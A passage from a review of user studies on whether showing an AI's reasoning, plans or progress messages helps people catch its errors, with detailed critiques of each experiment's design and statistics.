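Other experiments varied the quality of the reasoning instead of its amount. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to accept or reject a chatbot's answers to six factual questions. Each person saw three sound explanations and three flawed ones. In each group of three, one explanation ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one ended with a sentence expressing doubt, and one had neither.

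People accepted 94% of answers with sound explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96% when the chatbot said it was certain of its reasoning, 91% when it said nothing about certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. Changing one sentence from certainty to doubt therefore made a difference of 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points between sound and flawed explanations. Trust ratings followed the same pattern.

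People accepted answers less often when the explanations were flawed, but they may have been rejecting correct answers. In the paper's printed example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed explanation puts Miami in California but still reaches the right answer, that it is not on the West Coast. If the other questions worked the same way, the experiment shows that people notice bad reasoning, but not whether this protects them from wrong answers. It also can't show whether reasoning raises or lowers trust overall, because everyone received an explanation or could open one.

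Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the explanation at once, showing it after a short delay, and having participants click to open it. But each format had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in acceptance. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning and found that more structure did not consistently improve people's judgements.

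*Critical or Compliant?* tested a wider range of mistakes on a larger sample. Its 800 participants each saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and edited some of it by removing an important premise or adding a contradiction or an invented detail. Separately, they made the wording hedged, neutral or confident. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

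| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Detection minus false alarms (points) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 23.9 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 | 2.33 |

Missing premises were the hardest errors to detect, probably because readers have to notice something that isn't there. Some participants may also have seen the gap but considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Either way, this makes it harder to rely on readers to check a model's reasoning, because missing premises were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models.

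Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures seem to include people who saw sound reasoning, because their average of about 46% is well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. So confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. If so, people became less willing to report errors but not necessarily worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

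Wording had no clear effect on trust or agreement in *Critical or Compliant?*, while statements of certainty raised trust in the study by Sun and colleagues. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Each of Sun's participants saw both certain and uncertain explanations, and an explicit sentence about certainty is easy to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants saw only one explanation each, so they had nothing to compare it to.

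### Reading without testing

In all five main experiments, people read the reasoning but had little help testing it, and in some they had little reason to do so. None of the displays offered a source to open, a calculation to run or a small case to try. Fernandes and colleagues let people ask the chatbot follow-up questions, but this only produced more text from the same model. They offered participants a bonus for correctly guessing their own scores, not for solving more problems. *Critical or Compliant?* used moral questions, which have no right verdict that a reader can look up, and gave each person a single case, so nobody could learn from feedback that the model was unreliable.

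*Critical or Compliant?* asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and about 60% still failed to notice a missing premise. People reading the same text in ordinary use get no such prompt and would probably catch fewer mistakes.

These experiments therefore show what happens when people judge reasoning by reading it. They barely tested checking, so they are not evidence that checkable steps fail. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment comparing questions whose answers people can check with one click, using a calculator or a search, with questions they cannot check this way. If showing the reasoning improves calibration only for the checkable questions, that would strongly support the verifiability argument.

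### How far fluency explains the results

Some results fit the fluency account, under which well-written reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made judgements about tutoring with the help of an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, tutors followed it 66% of the time if they saw only its suggestion and 75% if they also saw written reasoning. For online participants, the rates were 76% and 80%. Highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect, which suggests that the prose itself was persuasive. The study by Sun and colleagues also fits this account, since its certainty statements changed how many answers people accepted without adding evidence about the question.

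Other results don't fit so well with the idea that persuasive writing is the main influence. In the study by Palod and colleagues, full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. In the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations helped people correct the AI's mistakes. If persuasive writing were the main influence, more persuasive explanations should also have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with 320 people, who saw an AI's prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Neutral and mildly persuasive explanations made people follow the AI more often, but the effect tapered off for extremely persuasive ones. None of the explanations changed people's accuracy.

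Fernandes and colleagues found that people shown summaries trusted the system more and found it more interesting, but their scores did not fall. If the summaries had simply persuaded people to follow the AI, scores should have moved towards 5, which is what copying its answers would earn. The higher trust is therefore weaker support for the fluency explanation than it may seem. The full-trace group's scores did move towards 5, but the confound affects that group.

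*Critical or Compliant?* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it varied both how visible the mistake was and how confident the text sounded. People were 30 percentage points more likely to report a contradiction than a missing premise. Changing the wording from hedged to confident changed reporting by 10 points. Contradictions also lowered agreement with the verdict, while the wording had no clear effect on it. In this experiment, whether the mistake was visible in the text mattered more than how confident the text sounded, though confident prose may discourage people from looking for mistakes.

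## Experiments that plant an error for readers to find

To measure how well people find mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, and the simplest way is to plant them. They introduce an error into one step of a correct worked solution and record which step they changed. Participants see either the changed solution or a correct one, say whether it contains an error and, if so, name the step. *Critical or Compliant?* also planted errors, but its participants only had to say whether the reasoning contained one.

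One problem in the study by Zhou and colleagues is to find the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The correct answer is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. A solution with a planted error might convert six inches to 0.6 feet, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 square feet. The multiplication is correct but the lengths are wrong, so a reader who objects to "6 × 12" has detected the error but has not traced it to the conversion.

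### One solution in four displays

Zhou and colleagues used school arithmetic problems and an existing set of faulty solutions to them. The solutions had four to seven steps and covered nine kinds of error, including wrong calculations, missing steps and failed unit conversions. A language model turned each solution into four displays with the same steps. The first was plain text. The second showed one step at a time, with each quantity in its own color. The third showed the steps as lines of simple code, and the fourth showed them as a graph, with quantities as points and operations as the links between them. Each of the 125 undergraduates in the study used only one display.

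| Display | Correct judgements of whether the solution had an error | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers did significantly better with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, both in accuracy and in locating the error. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three displays, so the study gives little reason to prefer a graph to highlighted steps. The differences in time were not significant either. The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error for at least two of them. The separate comparisons of each display with plain text are more reliable.

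The benefit may have come from features that all three interactive displays shared, rather than from the drawing or the code. Each display put a summary of the problem's key numbers beside the working and used the same color for a quantity wherever it appeared. Someone checking whether the floor was 10 tiles wide or 12 could look at the summary, while a reader of the plain version had to find the number in the problem. Participants mostly rated these features as helpful, but they saw all of them together, so their ratings don't show how much each one helped.

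### Nine faulty solutions in ten

Because each participant saw only one correct solution, the experiment produced just 125 judgements of correct solutions, about 31 per display. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, an estimate from 31 judgements could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

The accuracy scores barely reflect false alarms, because correct solutions make up only a tenth of each score. With the graph, participants could have reached 85.6% accuracy by noticing 84% of the errors and raising no false alarms, or by noticing 95% of the errors and rejecting every correct solution. For plain text, the same calculation gives a detection rate between 71% and 82%. These ranges do not overlap, so participants noticed more errors with the graph, whatever their false-alarm rates. But their ability to tell incorrect solutions from correct ones could have improved or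 worsened.

The localization scores are stronger evidence. Someone who marked every solution as faulty and picked a step at random would be right only about one time in five, so suspicion alone could not produce a score of 85%. Suspicion might raise the score a little, since a suspicious reader is more likely to report a vague doubt about a step.

Seeing so many errors may also have changed how participants judged the solutions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When 90% were cancerous, they labeled more than half of the normal cells as cancerous.

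The effect is probably weaker for arithmetic, because a reader can redo the sum. The students in the cell experiment also knew the proportions in advance and judged more than a thousand images. Still, a participant who has found errors in the first six solutions will probably look harder at the seventh. In ordinary use, most answers to easy questions are right, so readers expect them to be right and probably miss more errors than these participants did.

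Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought was too many for people to stay focused. But each person did not have to see all nine kinds of error. If each person had judged five correct and five faulty solutions, with the kinds of error rotated across participants, the experiment would have taken the same time and produced about 156 judgements of correct solutions per display.

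### Six ways of writing the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used a more even mix, with errors in 173 of the 400 solutions that participants judged. GPT-5 solved each problem in six ways: answering directly, reasoning in plain steps, writing several solutions and taking a vote, planning before solving, splitting the problem into smaller ones, and applying a general template for similar problems. Each of the 50 student participants checked one problem in all six formats, and some of the solutions had a planted error.

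| Format | Errors noticed | Discrimination (points) | Right step, when participants named one | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 83.7 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 84.0 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 81.0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
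| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 76.6 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 71.5 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 78.9 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Participants noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format. The formats differed mainly in how often participants could locate the errors. Among all faulty solutions, including those for which participants named no step, they identified the right step in 21 of 24 with plain steps (88%) and 12 of 24 with a plan (50%).

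The localization gap is between the best format and one of the worst, picked out after the results were known. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between two formats chosen in advance, but it is more likely to do so between formats picked this way. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in only six problems for these two formats, so a single confusing error could account for several of the failures. The evidence for the false-alarm gap is much weaker, because it is a difference of only three judgements, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

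Participants may have had trouble with plans because a plan and its solution both describe the same operation. If the planted error is in the plan, a reader may reasonably point to the line that carries it out. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but in another part of the study they asked which step was most important for reaching the answer. In most formats, participants agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

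The researchers have thin evidence for their conclusion that people prefer formats that don't help them check, since the plan format beat plain steps by only 13 to 11 in the overall vote. Participants most often chose the smaller-problems format as the one that made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. They were not far wrong, since that format ranked second for locating errors, though it also had the most false alarms.

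Participants also intended to check less when shown the plan than when shown the direct answer. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), the plan averaged 2.64 and the direct answer 1.84. A visible plan may therefore make an answer seem to need less checking even when the plan makes errors harder to find.

The study's design probably contributed to the high detection rates. Each participant read the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the answer and help them spot the mistake in a faulty one. The study also used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and only 27 of the 140 that the researchers tried met that condition. People who see a harder problem once, in one format, would probably notice fewer errors.

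### Why plain text did worst in one study and best in the other

The two studies' findings on plain text can both be true, because they compared plain step-by-step reasoning, the only format they share, with different alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found it worse than a graph, and Lim and colleagues found it better for locating the error than a plan followed by a solution. These results would conflict only if adding structure of any kind made reasoning easier to check.

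Zhou and colleagues rearranged a fixed set of steps, so readers had the same reasoning to check but less searching to do. Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for each format. They acknowledge that their formats differed in length, wording and detail. A plan or template also added text for the reader to check. In terms of the cost-benefit account, a good display reduces the effort of checking, while extra reasoning can increase it.

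The plain formats also differed. Lim and colleagues divided every solution, including the plain ones, into separate numbered steps. Zhou and colleagues separated steps mostly in their interactive displays and gave the plain-text group ordinary paragraphs. Lim's plain format may therefore already have included some of what helped in Zhou's interactive displays.

Showing a plan-and-solution answer in Zhou's graph would help separate these effects. If people located errors well there, the layout would matter more than the extra text. If they still pointed to the wrong step, the duplication in the reasoning would be the more likely problem. Until someone tests this, the two studies together support separating steps and keeping the problem's numbers in view, but not asking the model to write more structured reasoning.

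### Marking suspect steps in long traces

The arithmetic solutions were short enough to read in full, but reasoning traces can run to more than a hundred steps, including abandoned attempts and corrections. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that marks suspect steps so that readers can start with those.

ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "let us consider this approach". A language model then lists the earlier sentences that each remaining sentence depends on. The system checks factual claims with a web search. To check the logic, it uses a model to translate each sentence and its premises into formulas, and a solver program tests whether the sentence follows from the premises.

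In one example, a trace has the wrong launch year for the Hubble Space Telescope, 1992 instead of 1990, and correctly subtracts that year from 2025. ReasonDiag marks the date as an error and the subtraction as a step that depends on it. Red arcs connect each error to the later steps it affects, and clicking on the error shows the evidence against it.

The researchers tested the detector on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, with errors that models had made on their own. Averaged across the traces, it found 80% of the errors that human annotators had labeled, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it marked were wrong.

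Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a missed error may force someone to search the whole trace. But about 44% of the detector's false alarms occurred because it treated an earlier step as wrong and then marked steps that depended on it. In one trace, it wrongly rejected a statement about sums of consecutive integers and marked 18 sentences in a row. A reader who follows the arcs back can dismiss all 18 marks by checking that statement, but one who sees only the block of red may conclude that most of the reasoning is wrong.

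Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The researchers say the system works better than reading plain text alone, but they had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found. Both traces contained errors, so the researchers could not tell from the interviews whether the marks led people to reject sound reasoning. It is also unclear whether readers would skip the unmarked sentences, which contain about a fifth of the errors.

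*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared structured views of long traces with the raw text. Its 18 participants understood the model's strategy better with the structured views and found the task less demanding. The experiment did not test whether they could find mistakes, so it does not show that structured views improve checking.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant errors can compare displays fairly, because they know the right answer and can put the same mistake in each display. However, a display that helps readers find planted errors may not help them find the errors that models make on their own.

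Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested color-coding, one of the features in Zhou's displays, on mistakes that models had made themselves. Their method colors the facts in a question and the places where the answer uses them, and Zhou and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for their own color-coding. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw the answers with colored highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

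With highlights, students accepted 84.5% of the correct answers, up from 78.8% without them, but they recognized only 54.8% of the wrong ones, down from 72.2%. The difference between the percentages of correct and wrong answers they accepted therefore fell from 51 points to 39. The drop on wrong answers is about two and a half times its standard error, but the gain on correct answers could easily be chance. Students also spent 47 seconds per answer with highlights instead of 62, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

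Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still improve overall accuracy, because models are usually right. At the rates they measured, highlights would improve it if the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. The improvement would come from people accepting more correct answers, but they would also miss more errors.

Highlights may work differently for errors that a researcher plants and errors that a model makes. If a researcher changes a number in a correct solution, matching colors can draw attention to the difference between the solution and the question. If a model's solution leaves out an important fact, the highlights may leave it out too, and the colors then direct the reader to the same incomplete set of facts. This is only a possible explanation for the different results, because Zhou's displays had other features and the experiments used different questions.

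People can also do badly on natural errors without highlights. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims with explanations from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell below chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on those with correct explanations, so they seem not to have noticed a difference. Detection rates in Lim's study were above 90%, but the tasks were too different to show how much of the gap comes from planting errors.

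Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones because they tend to occur on problems that are difficult for the model and perhaps for the reader too. They can also look more consistent with the surrounding text. In one ReasonDiag trace, the model first described a baseball statistic as uncertain, then repeated it without that caveat and used it in its answer. Changing one number in a correct solution would not reproduce this gradual loss of uncertainty.

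Planted errors may not be equivalent to natural ones, even when the wrong steps closely match. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on multiplication solutions with planted mistakes. These covered nearly all the kinds of mistakes the models made themselves, but the training did not teach the models to correct their own errors. The study was of language models, so it does not show that practice with planted errors would fail for people.

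Zhou and colleagues gave each of their nine kinds of error equal weight, but some kinds occur naturally more often than others. If the hardest kinds to notice are also the most common, as missing premises were in *Critical or Compliant?*, an equally weighted average could overestimate how many mistakes a reader would catch in practice.

Asking people to name a faulty step also doesn't test whether they would notice that the AI misread the request. The shop's $90 average came from such a misreading, although every step was correct.

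## Experiments in which people check plans and steps as they go

In the experiments described so far, people mostly read reasoning that the AI had already finished. In other experiments, people judged, approved or changed the steps before the final answer. This lets a person stop an error before later steps build on it, but the person can also make a correct step wrong.

### Checking a claim one fact at a time

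He and colleagues asked 233 online participants to decide whether ten factual claims were true, including the claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services. For that claim, people in the stepwise group first saw the claim and three smaller facts that GPT-3.5 had split it into, such as that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to the agreement. For each fact in turn, they read three Wikipedia passages and marked the fact true, false or uncertain. After marking all three, they saw the AI's verdict on the whole claim, with its answers on the three facts beside their own. They then judged the claim true or false.

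A verdict-only group read all the passages on one page and gave an answer, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Another group did the same but also saw the AI's smaller facts and its answer for each. The last group followed the stepwise procedure and rated how useful each passage was. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims. The acceptance rates below come from the published accuracy for each claim.

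| Group | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination (points) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86.5% | 66.0% | 20.5 | 71% |
| Verdict and the AI's steps | 85.7% | 75.6% | 10.1 | 67% |
| Stepwise checking | 79.7% | 65.6% | 14.1 | 66% |
| Stepwise checking and ratings | 74.4% | 67.8% | 6.6 | 62% |

Stepwise checking did not improve results overall. At least 88% of every group got the treaty claim right, so there was little room for improvement on that claim.

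People who checked the AI's steps accepted wrong verdicts 10 points less often than people who only saw the steps, but about as often as people who saw no steps. He and colleagues conclude that the stepwise procedure helps when the AI's advice is misleading, but checking seems only to have undone the harm of showing the steps.

The results for single claims are less consistent than the averages. When the AI wrongly accepted a claim about a species of moth, 26% of the stepwise group judged the claim correctly, compared with 9% of the verdict-only group. But the stepwise group did worse on a claim about the luxury travel company Belmond, which the AI wrongly rejected. Only 15% of them judged it correctly, compared with 33% of the verdict-only group.

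A likely reason is that checking facts separately made people more likely to answer "false". On the five true claims, the stepwise group was right 63% of the time and the verdict-only group 75%. On the five false claims, the stepwise group was right 69% of the time and the verdict-only group 66%. A claim made of three facts is false if any one of them is, so each fact gives people another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, as each step does in a long solution. For one true claim, about a Wampanoag chief's naval service, the passages didn't show whether one of the three facts was true, and accuracy was 80% in the verdict-only group and 50% in the stepwise group. Ten claims are too few to establish the pattern, but it suggests that stepwise checking protects people mainly when the AI has accepted something false.

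He and colleagues also argue that the procedure works for people who pay attention to the steps. They divided the two stepwise groups in half by how accurately each person had judged the smaller facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the claims right, which only matched the verdict-only group, and the other half got 58%. But accuracy on the smaller facts reflects skill as much as attention, and people who judge small facts well would probably judge whole claims well under any procedure.

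The half who worked more accurately on the steps were no better at resisting bad advice. When a person's first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, both halves kept their answer about 55% of the time. The more accurate half did make better use of good advice. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the other half.

The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes. This may have favored the verdict-only group, because it probably removed more hasty people from the shorter procedures than from the stepwise ones. He and colleagues also chose only claims that the AI had split correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a bad split.

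### Prompts that demand more effort

He and colleagues added the passage ratings to make people read more carefully. Participants rated each passage as useless, partly supporting the fact, fully supporting it or contradicting it. Each claim had three facts with three passages each, so participants had to make 90 ratings over ten claims. The bonus for a correct final answer was only 5 pence.

The ratings made results worse. Final accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, and people also judged the smaller facts less accurately. They reported more mental effort than any other group. When the AI disagreed with a correct answer, they kept their answer 46% of the time, compared with 65% for stepwise checking without ratings. He and colleagues suggest that the extra work left people less sure of themselves and more inclined to follow the AI. In terms of the checking formula, the ratings made each check take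 more effort without raising the share of mistakes it caught.

Putting more effort into checking may also help in other forms. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a tool that adds prompts to the sentences of a chatbot's search answer. The prompts are based on a list of common kinds of false statement and suggest what to check, without giving a verdict on the sentence. In a study of 16 people, the tool significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but they took longer and found the work more demanding than with tools that give a verdict.

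This is weak evidence because so few people took part, and the project summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size. It also gives no false-alarm rate, and people prompted to doubt every line might also reject more true statements. If the benefit is real, it may be because readers learn from the prompts what kind of mistake to look for, whereas rating usefulness only requires them to label what they have read.

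### Approving and editing an agent's plan

Plans are harder to check than the facts produced by splitting a claim. A person can judge those facts in any order, but each step of a plan matters only through what the software later does with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm.

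About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action before the agent carried it out. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was faulty and three where it was correct. In the table, the "hands-off" group could change neither the plan nor the actions. The last four columns give the share of correct results.

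| Task | Agent's plan | Hands-off group who trusted the plan | Hands-off | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Faulty | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Faulty | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
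| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Across the two groups that could not edit plans, people trusted faulty plans about as often as correct ones (87% of each).

The researchers' labels make participants look somewhat worse calibrated than they were. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers labelled the credit-card plan faulty, but it usually produced a correct outcome, so people who trusted it were usually right but counted as miscalibrated. Comparing trust with actual results is fairer, but trust still did not follow them. Between 79% and 94% of the hands-off group trusted each plan, although the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

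The currency task shows how a faulty plan can look fine. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan covered both exchanges but put them in one main step, and because the agent could take only one action per step, it left one exchange out. Someone comparing the plan with the request would find nothing missing. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but few people applied it, and only 13% got a correct result even when they could change both the plan and the actions. One participant wrote of the planning stage, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

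The researchers suggest showing the agent's predicted action next to each step while people edit the plan. A step with two exchanges would then have only one action beside it, so people could see the problem without remembering the rule. The verifiability argument supports this kind of change because it makes hidden faults easier to see.

For the trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, but when carrying it out the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking the actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Approving each action can stop such a mistake before the agent books anything, which reviewing its finished work cannot. But more than three quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice still got a wrong result.

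Involving people did the most harm when the plan was already correct. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan but did not check the actions got correct results 75% of the time, compared with 95% for the hands-off group. Editing also lowered the average quality of the other two correct plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The experiment may have encouraged this, because people given editing tools and a tutorial may assume the plans need work.

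On average, the group with both kinds of involvement got correct results 56% of the time and the hands-off group 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust match the results better, and both lowered people's confidence and made the work more demanding. Unlike researchers in some other experiments, these researchers did not prompt anyone to question a plan's assumptions.

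Even when the final plan was fully correct, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Users would then have fewer errors to fix, but they would still have just as many chances to damage a correct plan.

### Editing the reasoning itself

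Some systems let people correct the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the corrected version. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) shows the reasoning as a graph in which a user can flag a doubtful step, delete a step and everything that follows from it, or add a new step.

In their example, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model is asked how many legs are now on the farm. It correctly counts 9 × 4 = 36 cow legs and 31 × 2 = 62 chicken legs, for a total of 98, but then adds two for the farmer and answers 100. The user prunes the step about the farmer, which corrects the answer to 98 in less than 15 seconds.

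Pather and colleagues tested the system with 24 participants, mostly from computer science and related fields. People in the main comparison group could read the reasoning but could only accept the answer or ask for a completely new solution.

| Measure | Read only | Edit with Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, correct | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no reasoning questions, correct | 79.5% | 94.1% |
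| Planning tasks, correct | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Seconds per task | 410.5 | 285.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 4.6 |

These gains are much larger than those in the plan study, but they are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report group sizes, significance tests or how many problems each person solved. Pather and colleagues say they used the official test set of 1,319 arithmetic problems. At 285 seconds per problem, going through the set once would take more than 100 hours, so it is unclear how many of the answers behind the 91.7% came from participants.

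The experiment also had no group working without AI. University students can usually do school arithmetic, so the participants may have supplied answers they could have found alone. Pather and colleagues don't report how often an edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, which was the main drawback of user involvement in the plan study. The average trust rating doesn't show whether the higher trust was justified.

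*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common frustration with chatbots: they repeat a mistake after a user has pointed it out. In the paper's system, the user edits the model's reasoning directly, as in a document with tracked changes. The software then shortens the text before the edit, emphasizes the edited part and removes most of the text after it. A second model condenses the result into a hint, which the original model uses to solve the problem again.

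The researchers tested this on a large set of hard science and mathematics problems. The model solved 54% of them at the first attempt. The total rose to 65% after one round of corrections in an ordinary chat, compared with 75% after one round of editing. After four rounds, it was 80% with chat and 87% with editing.

These corrections came from a program, QAgent, rather than from people. QAgent compares the model's answer with a reference solution and identifies what is wrong. The results therefore show that the model follows a good correction more reliably when it is given as an edit. The experiment did not test whether users can find the mistake themselves, which people in the plan study found difficult.

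There is much less evidence from real users. Students from leading universities corrected the model on 200 difficult problems that it had first got wrong. Within four rounds they had reached a correct solution on 172, compared with 150 for QAgent. The researchers conclude from this that QAgent is a fair stand-in for people. But QAgent's total rose by exactly 50 in each of the last three rounds, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems based on QAgent's results. If so, the similar totals only weakly support using it in place of people. The test also could not measure false alarms, because every first answer was wrong, and it did not compare editing with chat for the students.

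The researchers warn that the model may also follow a mistaken edit and justify it. When a system responds better to corrections, the result depends more on whether the user is right. This helps people who can solve the problem themselves, but the participants who rewrote a correct alarm plan would have been better off if the agent had ignored their edits.

### Progress messages that ask for nothing

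Many agents report their steps as they work without asking anyone to approve them. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested such messages with 45 people in a stationary model of a car. In one example, the driver asks the assistant to navigate to a Mr. Bergheim, whose address is in an email, and to add a charging stop if the battery will fall below 10%. This takes about 45 seconds. One version of the assistant acknowledges the request, then stays silent until it finishes, while the other reports each result by voice and on screen, for example that it has found Lukas Bergheim in the driver's contacts.

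Each participant tried both versions, sometimes while also keeping a simulated car in its lane. Participants rated the assistant as much faster with progress messages, by about one standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. Ratings of the overall experience rose by 0.54 standard deviations and trust by 0.38, while reported effort fell by 0.26. So the messages did not burden people as the passage ratings and plan editing had.

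These ratings don't show whether the extra trust was justified, because the researchers didn't test whether participants caught errors. They used a prototype that kept the assistant's behavior comparable between versions, and participants read their requests aloud from a screen, so they had no particular Mr. Bergheim in mind. In a real car, the message about Lukas Bergheim would state an assumption, and a driver who wanted Lukas's brother could object before the route was ready. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to make the assistant choose the wrong contact on some trips and count how many drivers noticed.

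In interviews, participants told Kirmayr and colleagues that they would want detailed messages at first, fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This agrees with the cost-benefit account, since a message is less worth reading when mistakes are rare. However, drivers would judge reliability by the mistakes they noticed, so those who missed the most mistakes would reduce the messages soonest.

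## Studies of stated assumptions

A plain-English request rarely specifies how to treat every column of a dataset, so an AI system that analyzes data has to make choices the user never mentioned. Researchers noticed early on that users had trouble finding these choices. In 2023, Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts check AI-written analyses and observed that they often spotted errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In one task, the AI had to identify which hotels ranked worse than they had in 2021. It wrote that it was assuming a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column was actually a flag, and an analyst who read the stated assumption could check the column without first working through the code.

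The observation is suggestive, but Gu and colleagues did not set out to test it. The AI happened to state its assumptions in some tasks and not in others. The tasks also differed in their data and in the kind of mistake, so the mistakes that came with stated assumptions may have been easier to see for those reasons.

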